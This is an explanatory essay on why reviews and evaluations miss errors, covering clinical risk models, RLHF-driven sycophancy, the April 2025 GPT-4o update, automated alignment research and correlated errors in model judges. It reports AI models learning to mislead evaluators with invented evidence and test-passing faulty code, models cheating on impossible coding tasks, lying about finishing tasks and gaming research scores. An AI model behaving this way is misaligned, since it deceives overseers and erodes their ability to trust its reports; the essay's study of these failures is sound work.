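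The AUC is the standard measure of how well a model separates survivors from non-survivors. It is the chance that a random survivor has a higher predicted chance of survival than a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. A useless model scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the patients with the worse prognosis now do even worse.

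van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects, and found harmful models with a stable or rising AUC without assuming extreme effects. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

If doctors withdraw care from a patient with a brain haemorrhage because a score predicts a poor outcome, the patient's death makes the score look more accurate. *Prognostication after intracerebral hemorrhage*, a review, explains that this bias is hard to measure, partly because some of those patients would have died anyway. The developers of one score, max-ICH, tried to avoid the bias by excluding patients whose care doctors had limited early on.

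### Why falling accuracy can mean success

Suppose instead that a model predicts heart attacks in a population where nobody gets preventive treatment. Of 100 high-risk people, 40 would have a heart attack, as would 10 of 100 low-risk people. Doctors use the model to treat the high-risk group, and its heart attacks fall from 40 to 15. The AUC falls too, since the two groups have become more alike:

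| Model | AUC before and after | Bad outcomes before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy | 0.60 → 0.71 | 100 → 120 deaths |
| Heart attacks | 0.70 → 0.56 | 50 → 25 heart attacks |

A hospital that judged these models by their AUC would keep the one that causes deaths and withdraw the one that prevents heart attacks. A falling AUC doesn't prove that a model is helping patients, though, because AUC can also fall when a model predicts poorly for new patients.

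Calibration is a second common test. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance, 40% have the outcome. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a surprising theorem about it, under these assumptions:

1. The model sorts patients into two groups, and the treatment and the outcome are both yes-or-no.
2. Before the model, doctors treated everybody or nobody.
3. With the model, they treat one group and not the other.
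4. The mix of patients stays the same.
5. The model was calibrated on the data from before its use.

The model is then still calibrated after deployment if and only if, in each group, either the treatment didn't change or the treatment has no effect. The proof, which van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) set out in the preprint of the same title, depends on one equation for each group:

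change in outcome rate = change in treatment × effect of treatment

For patients with fast tumours, this is −1 × 20 points = −20 points. The model predicts 40% survival but only 20% survive, so it is no longer calibrated. The model in the heart example also loses its calibration, since it predicts that 40% will have a heart attack and only 15% do. A model that stays perfectly calibrated in this setting has not changed anyone's outcome, so it was useless for choosing treatments.

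The theorem covers a single deployment without retraining. Loss of calibration at least shows that something has changed, but retraining can remove this sign. If the hospital retrains its radiotherapy model, the new model predicts 60% and 20%, both correct under the new policy. It is calibrated, its AUC is still 0.71, and retraining it again changes nothing, so the extra 20 deaths look like the normal course of the disease.

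Retraining the heart model could cause a different problem. The new model gives the high-risk group a 15% risk. If doctors treat only people above 20%, they stop treating this group, its heart attack rate returns to 40%, and the next model recommends treatment again, so no single model is stable. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that a random mixture of models can always be stable, even with such thresholds. But a stable mixture can still lead to poor care. In this example, it could score the group just above 20% four-fifths of the time and just below 20% otherwise, leaving one high-risk patient in five untreated.

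If doctors treat more intensively as a patient's risk score rises, retraining can settle on a misleading middle value. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. A score of 30% could be stable, because it prompts a mild treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The score would be accurate but would not show that the untreated risk is 50%.

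### What a random holdout reveals

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose keeping a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of patients whose doctors receive no risk score. These patients still get ordinary care, and developers retrain the model only on their outcomes. The updated score then estimates risk under ordinary care, rather than risk after doctors have responded to an earlier score.

Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. If developers retrained the score on all pregnancies, the women at highest risk would look safer than they were, because many had taken aspirin in response to their earlier scores. Retraining only on women who had a score but no aspirin wouldn't solve this. Doctors had reasons not to treat them, so these women, like released defendants, aren't a random sample.

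If the holdout is too small, the new model is inaccurate for everybody, and if it is too large, many patients go without a useful score. Under simplifying assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total loss from these two problems need only grow in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N. With eight times as many patients, the loss would be about four times as high, so the loss per patient would halve. Other ways of updating the model leave errors in the scores of the whole population.

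A holdout can also show whether using the model helps people. In the radiotherapy example, doctors would treat the holdout patients as before, and 40% of those with fast tumours would survive, compared with 20% of those in the scored group. With 100 such patients in each group, this difference would be about three times its standard error, so chance would be unlikely to explain it.

van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster trial for this purpose, which randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and not others. This also makes it less likely that a doctor will apply what they learned from scored patients to unscored ones. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier, but other treatments and policies may have changed at the same time.

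A holdout measures risk under ordinary care, not risk without any treatment. If doctors already give most high-risk patients a drug, the holdout data will include the drug's effect.

### When is it wrong to withhold a prediction?

A holdout does little harm on a video platform, where a visitor who sees a few badly chosen videos can close the page. A patient who gets no score, however, may miss a treatment. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) compare two real systems in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* to show how much the setting matters.

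SPARRA predicts the risk that a person in Scotland will need an emergency hospital admission within a year. General practitioners see the scores and may follow up high-risk patients more closely. Chislett and colleagues think a holdout could be defensible here because the score is one of many things a doctor considers, and any harm from withholding it is likely to be small and slow.

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates every 15 minutes whether a hospital patient is developing sepsis, and alerts staff who may have to act immediately to save the patient's life. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout unacceptable here, even with consent, because a missing alert could cause severe harm and people this ill cannot freely consent.

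Consent is difficult even in the milder case. Volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may be wrong for everybody else. Asking a random sample for permission has the same problem if many refuse. Random selection without consent gives better data, but withholds potentially useful information from people without their knowledge, which could damage their trust in the health service.

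The strongest argument against withholding a score depends on the score being helpful. Before anyone has tested its effect on patients, this may be false, as it was in the radiotherapy example. Doctors can be uncertain whether patients are better off with the model, which makes a randomised trial much easier to justify. Chislett and colleagues note that this uncertainty ends once the model has proved effective. A later holdout therefore needs a different justification, which is that the scores will get worse for everyone without it.

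Sepsis is severe enough to make a holdout unacceptable, but its severity also makes an inaccurate model more dangerous. Instead of using a holdout, a hospital could record every treatment that followed an alert and estimate how each one affected the outcome. Chislett and colleagues doubt that any part of the health system yet keeps good enough records to do this.

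## Why do the errors that survive correction tend to be the hidden ones?

Reviewers can correct only the errors they notice, so the errors left after a review are mostly of the kinds they miss. This happens even if nobody reacts to the review. If passing the review earns a reward, the number of hidden errors can also grow.

### Filtering

Suppose a computer program contains 1,000 errors. Reviewers can recognise 900 of them, and the other 100 are of a kind they don't know to look for. If the review removes 95% of the recognisable errors, 45 of them remain, along with all 100 hidden ones. The hidden share rises from 10% to 69% because the review removed only recognisable errors.

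The review was still worth doing, since it cut the number of errors from 1,000 to 145. A second round would find only about 43 of those and leave about 102, and a third would find roughly two more. A manager who saw the number of errors found drop from 855 in the first round to 43 in the second might wrongly conclude that the program was almost clean.

Filtering can lead to an adaptive blind spot if the team responds to the falling error count by cutting back on other checks, such as customer trials, that might have exposed the hidden errors. Filtering alone doesn't create one, because the reviewers couldn't see those errors before they started either.

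### Optimisation

Hidden errors can multiply if a learner adjusts to pass the review. Many developers train language models this way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

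Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard idealised formula for the result:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, β is the strength of the optimisation, and Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

Suppose reviewers reward correct answers and hidden errors equally and give visible errors nothing. Let β be strong enough to make approved answers 20 times as likely relative to rejected ones. For 10,000 answers to easy questions and 10,000 to hard ones, the formula gives:

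| Questions | Correct | Visible errors | Hidden errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, before training | 9,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Easy, after training | 9,841 | 49 | 109 |
| Hard, before training | 100 | 9,800 | 100 |
| Hard, after training | 1,449 | 7,101 | 1,449 |

On the easy questions, correct answers replace almost all the visible errors, and hidden errors grow by only 9%. On the hard questions, the model rarely produces a correct answer for training to reinforce, so hidden errors grow more than fourteenfold.

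Approval is still as good a guide to correctness as before, because the share of approved answers that are wrong stays at about 1% for easy questions and 50% for hard ones. If convincing errors were rewarded more than correct answers, that share would grow and approval would become a worse guide, as Goodhart's law predicts. The law applies to optimisation rather than filtering, in which the measure doesn't affect which errors are made.

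### When optimisation makes a flaw worse

Shapira and colleagues derive an exact condition for training to increase sycophancy. Let p be the share of a model's answers that agree with a user's false belief before training. The change in that share is

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average among correcting ones. Sycophancy therefore grows if m₁ is larger and shrinks if m₀ is larger. It hardly changes if the model already corrects the user almost every time, because p is then close to zero.

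When optimisation is weak, the average rewards of answers that agree with the user and answers that don't are enough to predict whether sycophancy will rise or fall. Strong optimisation gives extra weight to the highest rewards, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can raise sycophancy even if agreeing answers have a lower average reward.

To measure how often reward models favor agreement over correction, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts that contained a user's mistake. They scored the answers with public reward models, and the agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of prompts. The team then sampled several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

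So the same pressure worsened the flaw on a large minority of prompts and corrected it on the majority. A developer who looked only at the overall average could miss the prompts where the flaw was getting worse. One proposed remedy is to subtract reward when the model agrees with false claims, but training against any detector can favour the errors it misses.

### Do models learn to mislead their evaluators?

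Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote short programs. The team trained both with rewards meant to imitate human approval, then compared their answers from before and after the training.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it.

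| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so filtering can't explain the rise. The wrong answers to those same questions had become more convincing. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote faulty code that was harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. The evaluators spent about as much time on each answer as before.

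In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results and found problems that weaken them as evidence about ordinary RLHF. The training program had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check whether it was true.

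This is an extreme version of the hard questions in the table above. The model couldn't work out the correct answer, so it could only improve at persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup.

The rerun covered only one of the three settings, did not repeat the human study, and changed several things at once. With the newer model and the passages cut short again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but may not fully explain why it became misleading.

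Wen and colleagues said they limited the reward model's information by design, since real evaluators can't read everything either. Evaluators in many workplaces do face that limit. But with this design, the experiment supports a narrower claim, that training for approval produces persuasive errors when neither the model nor its judge has the information needed to be right. It provides little evidence of how often this happens when they do have that information.

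*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar split between approval and honesty in a different test. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On one benchmark, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) all became more common. These results don't show how many readers would have been fooled.

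### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

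OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including some involving memory and fresher data. Another change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

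OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about its tone and style. Despite these concerns, OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

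The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the training had just started to reward. A model that had learned to please users would do well on it whether or not its advice was good. The raters had also written the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, since a person with a false belief tends to prefer an answer that agrees with it. An independent rater may not have the same belief.

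The testers, on the other hand, judged the model by something it had not been trained to maximise. OpenAI doesn't say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so we can't tell how good a warning their unease was or conclude that OpenAI should always listen to them. OpenAI is also tentative about the cause, and doesn't report in either account a test in which it removed only the new reward signal.

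Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before launch. The new tests should help OpenAI recognise sycophancy, but they won't reveal a flaw that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations won't catch everything and that it relies on real use to expose subtler problems.

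### Could automated safety research mislead its reviewers?

With GPT-4o, users could see the flaw and OpenAI could undo the update. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute consider a situation where neither may be possible. Their subject is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One leading proposal is to have AI agents do more and more of this research, so that each generation helps make the next one safe.

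Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents doing the research aren't "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Their argument has five main premises:

1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming.
2. This estimate depends on judgements that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically get wrong.
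3. Training agents for human approval concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are weakest.
4. Many pieces of evidence share assumptions and methods, so treating them as independent makes the assessment overconfident.
5. Trial and error can't safely correct the assessment, because the mistake might come to light only after people have deployed a dangerous system.

#### Can researchers measure what matters?

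Researchers can't safely test a suspect system by giving it the chance to cause a disaster. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these can teach them about the real system. This makes the first two premises plausible.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gives the best reply in *Alignment is not solved*. He agrees that there has been little progress on the hardest judgements, but thinks much of the research doesn't need them because its results are measurable. In one example, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers and closed 97% of the performance gap they were trying to close, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans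 in Alignment Research* (2026), but they also found ways to game the score.

In a later study, Anthropic used an automated research system to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in other models. The system closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score. It also outscored 28 human safety researchers, although only the system could revise its proposals after seeing results. More importantly for Goodhart's law, the best method still improved safety outside the original benchmarks, both in a separate audit of longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times larger.

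Checks like these can expose a method that improves only its own score. But someone still has to judge whether the audit measures the behaviour that matters in a much more capable system, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about that sort of judgement.

#### Do mistakes gather where reviewers are weakest?

Careful review removes most of the mistakes that reviewers can easily see, so most of those that survive are hard to see, even without optimisation. Bowkis and colleagues also claim that optimisation could make this problem worse in AI-written research than in human research, but whether the evidence supports this depends on the conditions. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, optimisation reduced the flaw they studied on most prompts. In Chandna and colleagues' replication, training for approval greatly improved accuracy once the model and its judge had enough information.

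Frontier alignment research may look more like the hard questions, where correct answers are rare and reviewers can't reliably recognise them. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model it is testing.

They cite evidence that current models misbehave when tasks get hard. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that mistakes are common, but they include only the mistakes that somebody caught, so they don't measure how many mistakes reviewers miss.

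Leike expects reviewers to keep up for long enough. He argues that people only need to build an AI researcher about as good as themselves, and that they will be able to read its work because they are experts in the same field. This is a good reason to expect that people can check early automated research, but reviewers who could understand any one paper may not have time to read thousands.

#### How much do ten papers prove?

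The fourth premise is the easiest to test with arithmetic. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is safe but all rely on the same theory of how such agents behave. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers were independent, the odds of safety would rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.1%.

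Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming agent would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, roughly ninety times higher. Another ninety papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 9%, but one good test of the theory could change it a lot.

Human research has this problem too. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) presents Wen and colleagues' results as a real-world demonstration of its theory about unstable training. A reader who counted both papers as evidence that RLHF misleads people would count the same experiment, with its shortened passages, twice.

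Leike suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times. This would expose flukes, but a reader objects in a comment under his essay that closely related models may share the same errors of judgement. Those judgements affect every part of the work, including what to plot and which patterns to mention, so reviewers can't check them separately.

A more promising reply is that readers who know AI-written papers often share hidden flaws can treat even a thousand of them as weak evidence. Automated research would then be less useful than its volume suggests, but it wouldn't make anybody overconfident. This works only if readers discount the papers enough, which is hard to judge when they don't know what the papers have in common.

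#### Is there really no safe feedback?

In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists could be wrong about it for decades without putting anyone in danger, but people who wrongly trusted a powerful scheming system might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

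The premise is too strong if it means that there is no useful feedback. Researchers can learn from weaker systems whose failures they can survive, and Leike expects progress to be gradual enough for them to adapt their methods along the way. He reports, for example, that simple changes to training nearly eliminated one kind of dangerous behaviour in Anthropic's models. Bowkis and colleagues respond that methods that work on systems people understand may fail on systems they don't. Results from today's models can't settle this disagreement, so the last premise is a better reason for caution than for predicting failure.

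Researchers can at least measure how much a review misses by testing it on work whose flaws they already know. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in research papers while another team, with its own AI assistance, tries to find them. In the opening example, planting 20 errors of the hidden kind would have revealed the problem, because the reviewers would have found none of them. But somebody would first have had to think of that kind of error.

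## Can a system find its errors by checking itself?

A system that could find its own errors would depend less on reviewers. Self-checking sometimes works, because many errors lead to contradictions or failed predictions. But if a check shares the error it is meant to detect, the system will miss that error every time.

### A fuel gauge that confirms itself

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who doesn't know whether her fuel gauge works. She can't see into the tank and doesn't remember when she last filled it. Each day she reads the gauge, believes it, and notes that the reading matches the amount of fuel in the tank. After ten days she has recorded ten matches and no errors, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

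Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Almost everyone agrees that something is wrong with it, but it is surprisingly hard to say which step fails. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. When the gauge reads "full", Roxanne has good reason to believe that the tank is full.
2. If so, she has good reason to believe that the gauge was right that day.
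3. If so, she has good reason to believe, after ten such days, that the gauge made no errors.
4. If so, she has good reason to believe that the gauge is reliable.
5. Therefore, she has good reason to believe that the gauge is reliable.

In Vogel's story the gauge is reliable, though Roxanne doesn't know it. Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Because the gauge is reliable, a reliabilist seems bound to accept the first premise. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains, Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that other theories have the same problem if they let a source provide knowledge before anyone knows that the source is reliable.

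Roxanne's reasoning is an example of epistemic circularity, a term from Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). An argument is epistemically circular if it defends a source's reliability with premises that come from that source. Anyone who accepts those premises is already relying on the conclusion in practice, but the argument isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense because the conclusion isn't one of the premises.

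Alston's main example was sense perception. If someone reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, I can check by looking for myself or by setting up a camera, but then somebody has to look at the photograph.

### Which step should we reject?

Some philosophers reject the first premise. They think Roxanne shouldn't believe anything the gauge shows until she has a separate reason to trust it, so she makes her mistake on the first day. Barnett defends a qualified version of this view. The rule is sensible for gauges, since Roxanne could compare hers with a dipstick. But she needs her eyes to read the dipstick, and a strict version of the rule would also require a separate reason to trust her eyes. Eventually she would run out of sources, and the rule would leave her knowing nothing.

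Rejecting a later premise also has odd results. If we reject the second premise, Roxanne could reasonably believe that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, yet be unsure whether the gauge is right. If we reject the fourth, she could reasonably believe that the gauge was right on all ten days and still have no view on whether it is reliable.

Alston accepts some circular support. If people can trust their perceptions without first proving that perception is reliable, a good record of past perceptions can justify believing that it is. He grants that this argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts perception. In a later book, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he also conceded that if crystal balls are reliable, their record can show it too.

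Philosophers still disagree about how much circularity to allow. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, oppose a blanket ban and think fairly modest restrictions would block the gauge argument. Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, is unconvinced by recent attempts to accept bootstrapped knowledge.

Titelbaum gives the most useful diagnosis for practical purposes in *Tell Me You Love Me*. He calls Roxanne's procedure a "no-lose investigation" because she knows before she starts that it might support the gauge but can't count against it. In another of his examples, a king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to describe his conquests, and to invent convincing ones if he has none. The king will hear a long list of conquests either way, so he can't learn from it whether the jester is a ladies' man.

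We can put this in terms of probability by comparing how likely Roxanne's record is if the gauge works and if it doesn't:

P(ten matches | gauge works) / P(ten matches | gauge is broken) = 1 / 1 = 1

A ratio of 1 does not change the odds. Suppose she checks the gauge with a dipstick, and a broken gauge would match it by chance one day in four. If the gauge were broken, ten matches in a row would have a probability of about one in a million, so they would be excellent evidence that the gauge works.

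### What shared error does to a second opinion

The dipstick is a good check because a fault in the gauge doesn't affect it. Many second opinions are less separate than this. Suppose two inspectors each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If their misses are correlated, the formula is

share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the share of faults that each inspector misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the inspectors always miss the same faults. If ρ is 0.6, both inspectors miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4% of the faults.

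| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Share of the first inspector's misses that the second catches | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% | 0.21% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 1% |

Wrongly assuming that inspectors miss faults independently leads to a proportionally larger underestimate when the inspectors are better. At a correlation of 0.6, the true share of missed faults is about 6 times what a manager assuming independence would expect if each inspector misses 10% of faults, and about 60 times if each misses 1%.

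The inspectors' misses can be correlated even if the inspectors never talk to each other. Suppose about 16% of faults are hard to see, and each inspector, working independently, misses 64% of the hard ones and none of the others. Each then misses 10% of all faults, and both miss the same 6.4%, which is a correlation of 0.6.

Adding inspectors helps less when their errors are not independent. Ten such inspectors would together miss about one fault in 550, while ten independent ones would miss one in ten billion.

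### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Software engineers have relied on independence in N-version programming, in which several programmers separately write a program to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, the majority should almost never be wrong.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported a test of this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment, and the researchers then ran it on a million more.

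Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of tests. But in 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. Based on their individual failure rates, this would have happened in only about 127 tests if the programs had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and some of these shared faults were subtle. For instance, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these values.

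Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, like the hard faults in the inspectors example. They also suggest that compilers and testing may remove the faults unique to one program and leave the shared ones. If so, the filtering described in the previous section would make the surviving errors more correlated as well as harder to see.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. But the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions. Knight and Leveson conclude only that the technique may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

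Knight and Leveson's own method had a similar limit. They identified failures by comparing each version with a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. If all 28 had shared a fault, the comparison would have missed it. They thought such a fault very unlikely, and it would only have strengthened their conclusion.

Disagreement between versions is still a useful warning, because at least one of them must be wrong. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed. Agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right. Some engineers nevertheless proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on huge numbers of cases and assuming they were correct whenever they agreed.

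Interest in N-version programming may be returning. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with many versions of the same program now that language models have made code cheap to produce. How well this works depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

### People judging their own biases

People who look for bias in themselves have an even less independent check, because they use the same mind that has the bias. Pronin, Lin and Ross found in 2002 that people tend to rate themselves as less prone to common biases than other people. Any one person might be right, but most people can't be less biased than the typical person.

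Intelligence doesn't seem to help people notice their own biases. In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich found that people with higher cognitive ability had a bias blind spot at least as large as everyone else's. One reason may be that people use introspection to judge whether they are biased, and a clever person who looks for favouritism in their own thoughts may just find better-sounding reasons for their opinion.

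### Do language models notice their own mistakes?

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested something similar in language models. He took a question with a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 = 3", and presented it in two ways. In one condition the error was part of the user's message. In the other, it appeared as something the model itself had just written, and the model could continue from there. The blind spot is

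1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

For example, if a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own text, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through the problem at length. The models often contained the knowledge needed to correct the error but didn't use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

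Tsui traces the problem to training. A typical training example contains no words like "wait" or "hold on", because people prefer polished answers to ones with visible corrections. A model trained on these examples gets almost no practice at correcting itself. When Tsui trained one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. If he is right about the cause, this is an adaptive blind spot, because the training that improved the models' answers also taught them not to go back over what they had written.

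Reasoning models, whose training contains many such corrections, had little or no blind spot. Some did slightly better with their own errors than with the user's. The leading models now reason before they answer, so this particular problem is probably much smaller than the 64.5% figure suggests.

However, Tsui planted most of the errors himself, and a model's real mistakes are often about things it doesn't know. When he took mistakes that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. We can't tell how many of the rest they had the knowledge to catch, but presenting a model's answer as someone else's work seems to be a weak check on its real mistakes.

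### Models that check other models

Tsui suggests passing one model's answer to a different model, so that the model checking the answer isn't the one that wrote it. This helps only if the second model doesn't make the same mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models do. They used the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they counted how often both had picked the same wrong answer:

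| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

The comparison with random guesses probably overstates how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Errors in the answer key could also distort the results, especially for the most accurate models, because two models that both give the right answer would be counted as making the same mistake. Plausible wrong answers are still a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another, because both models may choose them.

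Kim and colleagues then used some models to judge others. The judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves. Suppose a weaker model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. The judge shares 70 of its mistakes and marks them correct. The judge is also wrong about 30 questions that the weaker model got right, and marks those incorrect. The weaker model then scores 740 instead of 700. The judges underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers incorrect when their own answers were wrong.

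Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges also favour models that resemble them. Nine judge models marked the written answers of 39 models to thousands of hard questions, without an answer key. To measure similarity, Goel and colleagues had to allow for accuracy, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure is

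similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were often more accurate, but after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

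A judge without an answer key compares each answer with the one it would give, so it accepts mistakes that it shares, even if it has no preference for similar models. Roxanne's procedure has the same flaw.

The models in these experiments are now old, but both teams found that errors became more alike as models became more capable, so I don't expect newer models to solve the problem just by being better. Choosing a checker that differs from the model it checks may help more. Goel and colleagues also trained strong models on weaker models' answers, and the strong models gained more when the two were less alike.

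### What a system can catch from the inside

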